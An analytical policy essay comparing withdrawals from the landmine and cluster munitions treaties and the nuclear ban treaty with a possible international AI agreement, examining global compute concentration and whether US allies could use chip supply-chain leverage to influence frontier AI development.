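Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. The ICRC said that no state had renounced a global humanitarian treaty before. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), but they could not prevent it. Less than four months after Lithuania's exit took effect, it and two of its neighbours gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty too.

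| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These exits reduced the number of NATO states in the landmine treaty from 31 to 26. Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members. The National reports that Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028.

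The Polish and Baltic defence ministers argued in March 2025 that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". But ICBL-CMC cite a Latvian military assessment from January 2024 that advised against leaving the Ottawa Convention, and an Estonian one that found no need to leave as late as December 2024. In 2022, Finland's armed forces did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. ICBL-CMC campaign against mines, so they had reason to choose assessments that supported their case. Still, three armies had planned their defence without mines, so political judgments about Russia probably drove the exits more than urgent military need did.

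A member of the treaty cannot withdraw while it is at war, so a government that might want mines in a future war has to leave during peacetime. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would let it prepare for changes. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. In its draft law, Ukraine argued that it had joined in reliance on the assurances it received from Russia, Britain and the United States in 1994. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but Ukraine has continued to make and use mines.

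The five governments left the treaty because they were worried about Russia, which was also outside it and was laying mines across Ukraine. None of them cited America's absence as a reason. An AI agreement without the leading powers could likewise lose members that came to fear what a rival might do with the systems they had renounced. Allies might be much less worried by their own protector staying out.

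### What the nuclear ban has and has not changed

The nuclear ban has not led any state to give up a warhead. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017, and in 2023 Russia began stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus. The world total has fallen over the same period, but mainly because Russia and the United States kept dismantling warheads they had already retired.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has affected its members more than other states. It commits them to help victims of nuclear tests and clean up contaminated land. Members must also give twelve months' notice before leaving, which would delay a future government that wanted to host an ally's nuclear weapons. The treaty may also have encouraged investors in non-member states, such as the Dutch pension fund ABP, to sell their shares in nuclear weapons producers.

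The treaty may also have influenced what the nuclear powers say. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That November the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But Russia's threats over Ukraine had alarmed many governments by then, and they might have agreed on similar words without the treaty.

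### Who has the computing power for frontier AI

Computing power for AI is far more concentrated than landmines were. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, estimates that the US has about 75% of it in 2025–26, China 15%, the EU less than 5% and the rest of the world 5%. The research organisation Epoch AI found similar American and Chinese shares in a survey of chip clusters in May 2025, and described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. America's allies together therefore have less than a tenth of the total, since the rest of the world also includes countries such as India.

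China's share of compute depends on the measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11% by electrical power instead of chip performance. Under the forecast's assumptions for 2031, China has about 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, so the allies do not catch up.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that computing power is in allied countries, so an allied country's share can include machines that belong to American companies.

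Allied states' share of the computation used to train frontier AI models is close to zero. The writer Dror Poleg charts the computation behind notable AI models, using Epoch's database up to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

### Why restraint elsewhere removes little risk

If every country except the United States and China stopped all its AI computing, about nine-tenths of the world's capacity would keep running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. While TSMC's output is limited, chips that German companies, for example, stopped buying might go to American companies instead.

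Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London. A British law could apply directly to people who build frontier models, although Google could move much of their work to California.

Even a small share of the world's AI chips can be dangerous. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and 5% of that would be about 850,000. If 100,000 of them ran together for three months at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny. The chips in allied countries are spread over many sites and mostly busy with other work, so assembling such a cluster from them would take time. But a developer could build one there if it wanted to avoid limits elsewhere.

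If only the allies limit AI training, they remove little risk, because American and Chinese companies can still train whatever they like at home. The main benefit would come if the United States or China later accepted limits too. Rules already in force in allied countries would then make it harder for companies to move their training abroad.

The landmine example gives little reason to expect outsiders to copy this restraint. American commanders had other weapons that could do most of what mines did, and no large industry depended on selling mines. Frontier AI brings its developers tens of billions of dollars a year, and Washington and Beijing both consider it important to their national power. Moral pressure worked only intermittently on American landmine policy, and it would probably work less well on AI policy.

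### Whether allies could withhold what developers need

Some allies have more influence over the supply of AI chips than over their use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese companies make most of the photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in this process. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

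Cutting off these supplies would take effect at different speeds. A chip factory could keep using its existing lithography machines for years, so a Dutch refusal to sell new ones would mainly limit growth. Withholding spare parts and engineers would disrupt production much sooner. Photoresists keep for only months, and manufacturers cannot complete an AI processor without its memory. Japan or South Korea could therefore cause a shortage faster than the Netherlands could.

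Barrett's arithmetic works differently here because chipmakers need all these inputs, so one determined supplier country could interrupt production without waiting for a fourth or fifth member to join. But that country would also face Washington's anger alone. The first companies to suffer from a Dutch or Japanese embargo would be TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are based in Taiwan and South Korea. Both places rely on the United States for their security. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and Taiwan depends even more heavily on American support.

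Allies have used export controls many times, but in cooperation with Washington. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to export its most advanced machine to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of more chip-making equipment. These controls are good evidence that allied suppliers can hold back a great power's chip industry, because China still cannot buy the most advanced machines. They have also pushed China to develop its own equipment, so the effect may not last.

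In July 2019, Japan tried a similar measure against South Korea, another American ally. During a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. Production continued while Korean companies found other sources and their government paid for domestic substitutes. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after relations improved. A supplier may lose leverage once it has shown that it is willing to restrict exports.

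China's experience suggests that the United States will bargain when it needs something another country supplies. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers use in motors, weapons and electronics. By the end of the month, the two governments had agreed to suspend their latest restrictions on each other for a year. But China does not depend on American troops for its defence, so it had less to fear from a dispute than Japan or South Korea would.

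The United States claims authority over many foreign products that contain or rely on American technology. In December 2024 it used this claim to restrict sales of advanced memory chips to China, including chips made in South Korea. Because this power can block sales but not compel them, it would not directly defeat an allied embargo, though the United States could retaliate by withholding American parts.

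Washington could also make a serious argument that an embargo would help China. China already cannot buy the best lithography machines, so the United States would lose more if the allies stopped supplying both countries. The allies could avoid this by attaching conditions to sales instead of ending them. For instance, they could require large buyers of chips to report where the chips are and whether they are being used to train frontier models. American companies could meet such a condition far more cheaply than they could replace the supplies. No ally is known to have imposed such a condition or otherwise used chip supplies to change American AI policy.

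### What evidence would settle the dispute

Researchers could learn more about how such agreements affect outsiders from the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect in August 2025 despite American criticism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence that the rules changed what companies do, because several of these companies already published safety policies. It would be stronger evidence if they ran tests for the European market that they would otherwise have skipped, and then used the results to change the models they sold at home. If they instead released weaker versions in Europe, or released models later there, and changed nothing elsewhere, the rules would protect European customers without reducing the wider risk.

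How much the allies could physically disrupt supply depends on facts that companies mostly keep private, such as how many weeks of photoresist and memory chipmakers have in stock and how long they would take to approve another supplier. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could collect these figures and estimate how long an interruption would have to last before frontier training slowed.

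The political question of whether an ally would use its leverage over American objections is harder to study in advance. If an ally attached a safety condition to an export licence despite those objections and kept it for a year, that would be stronger evidence than any UN vote. If the ally dropped the condition within days of an American tariff threat, it would be hard to keep counting its factories as leverage.
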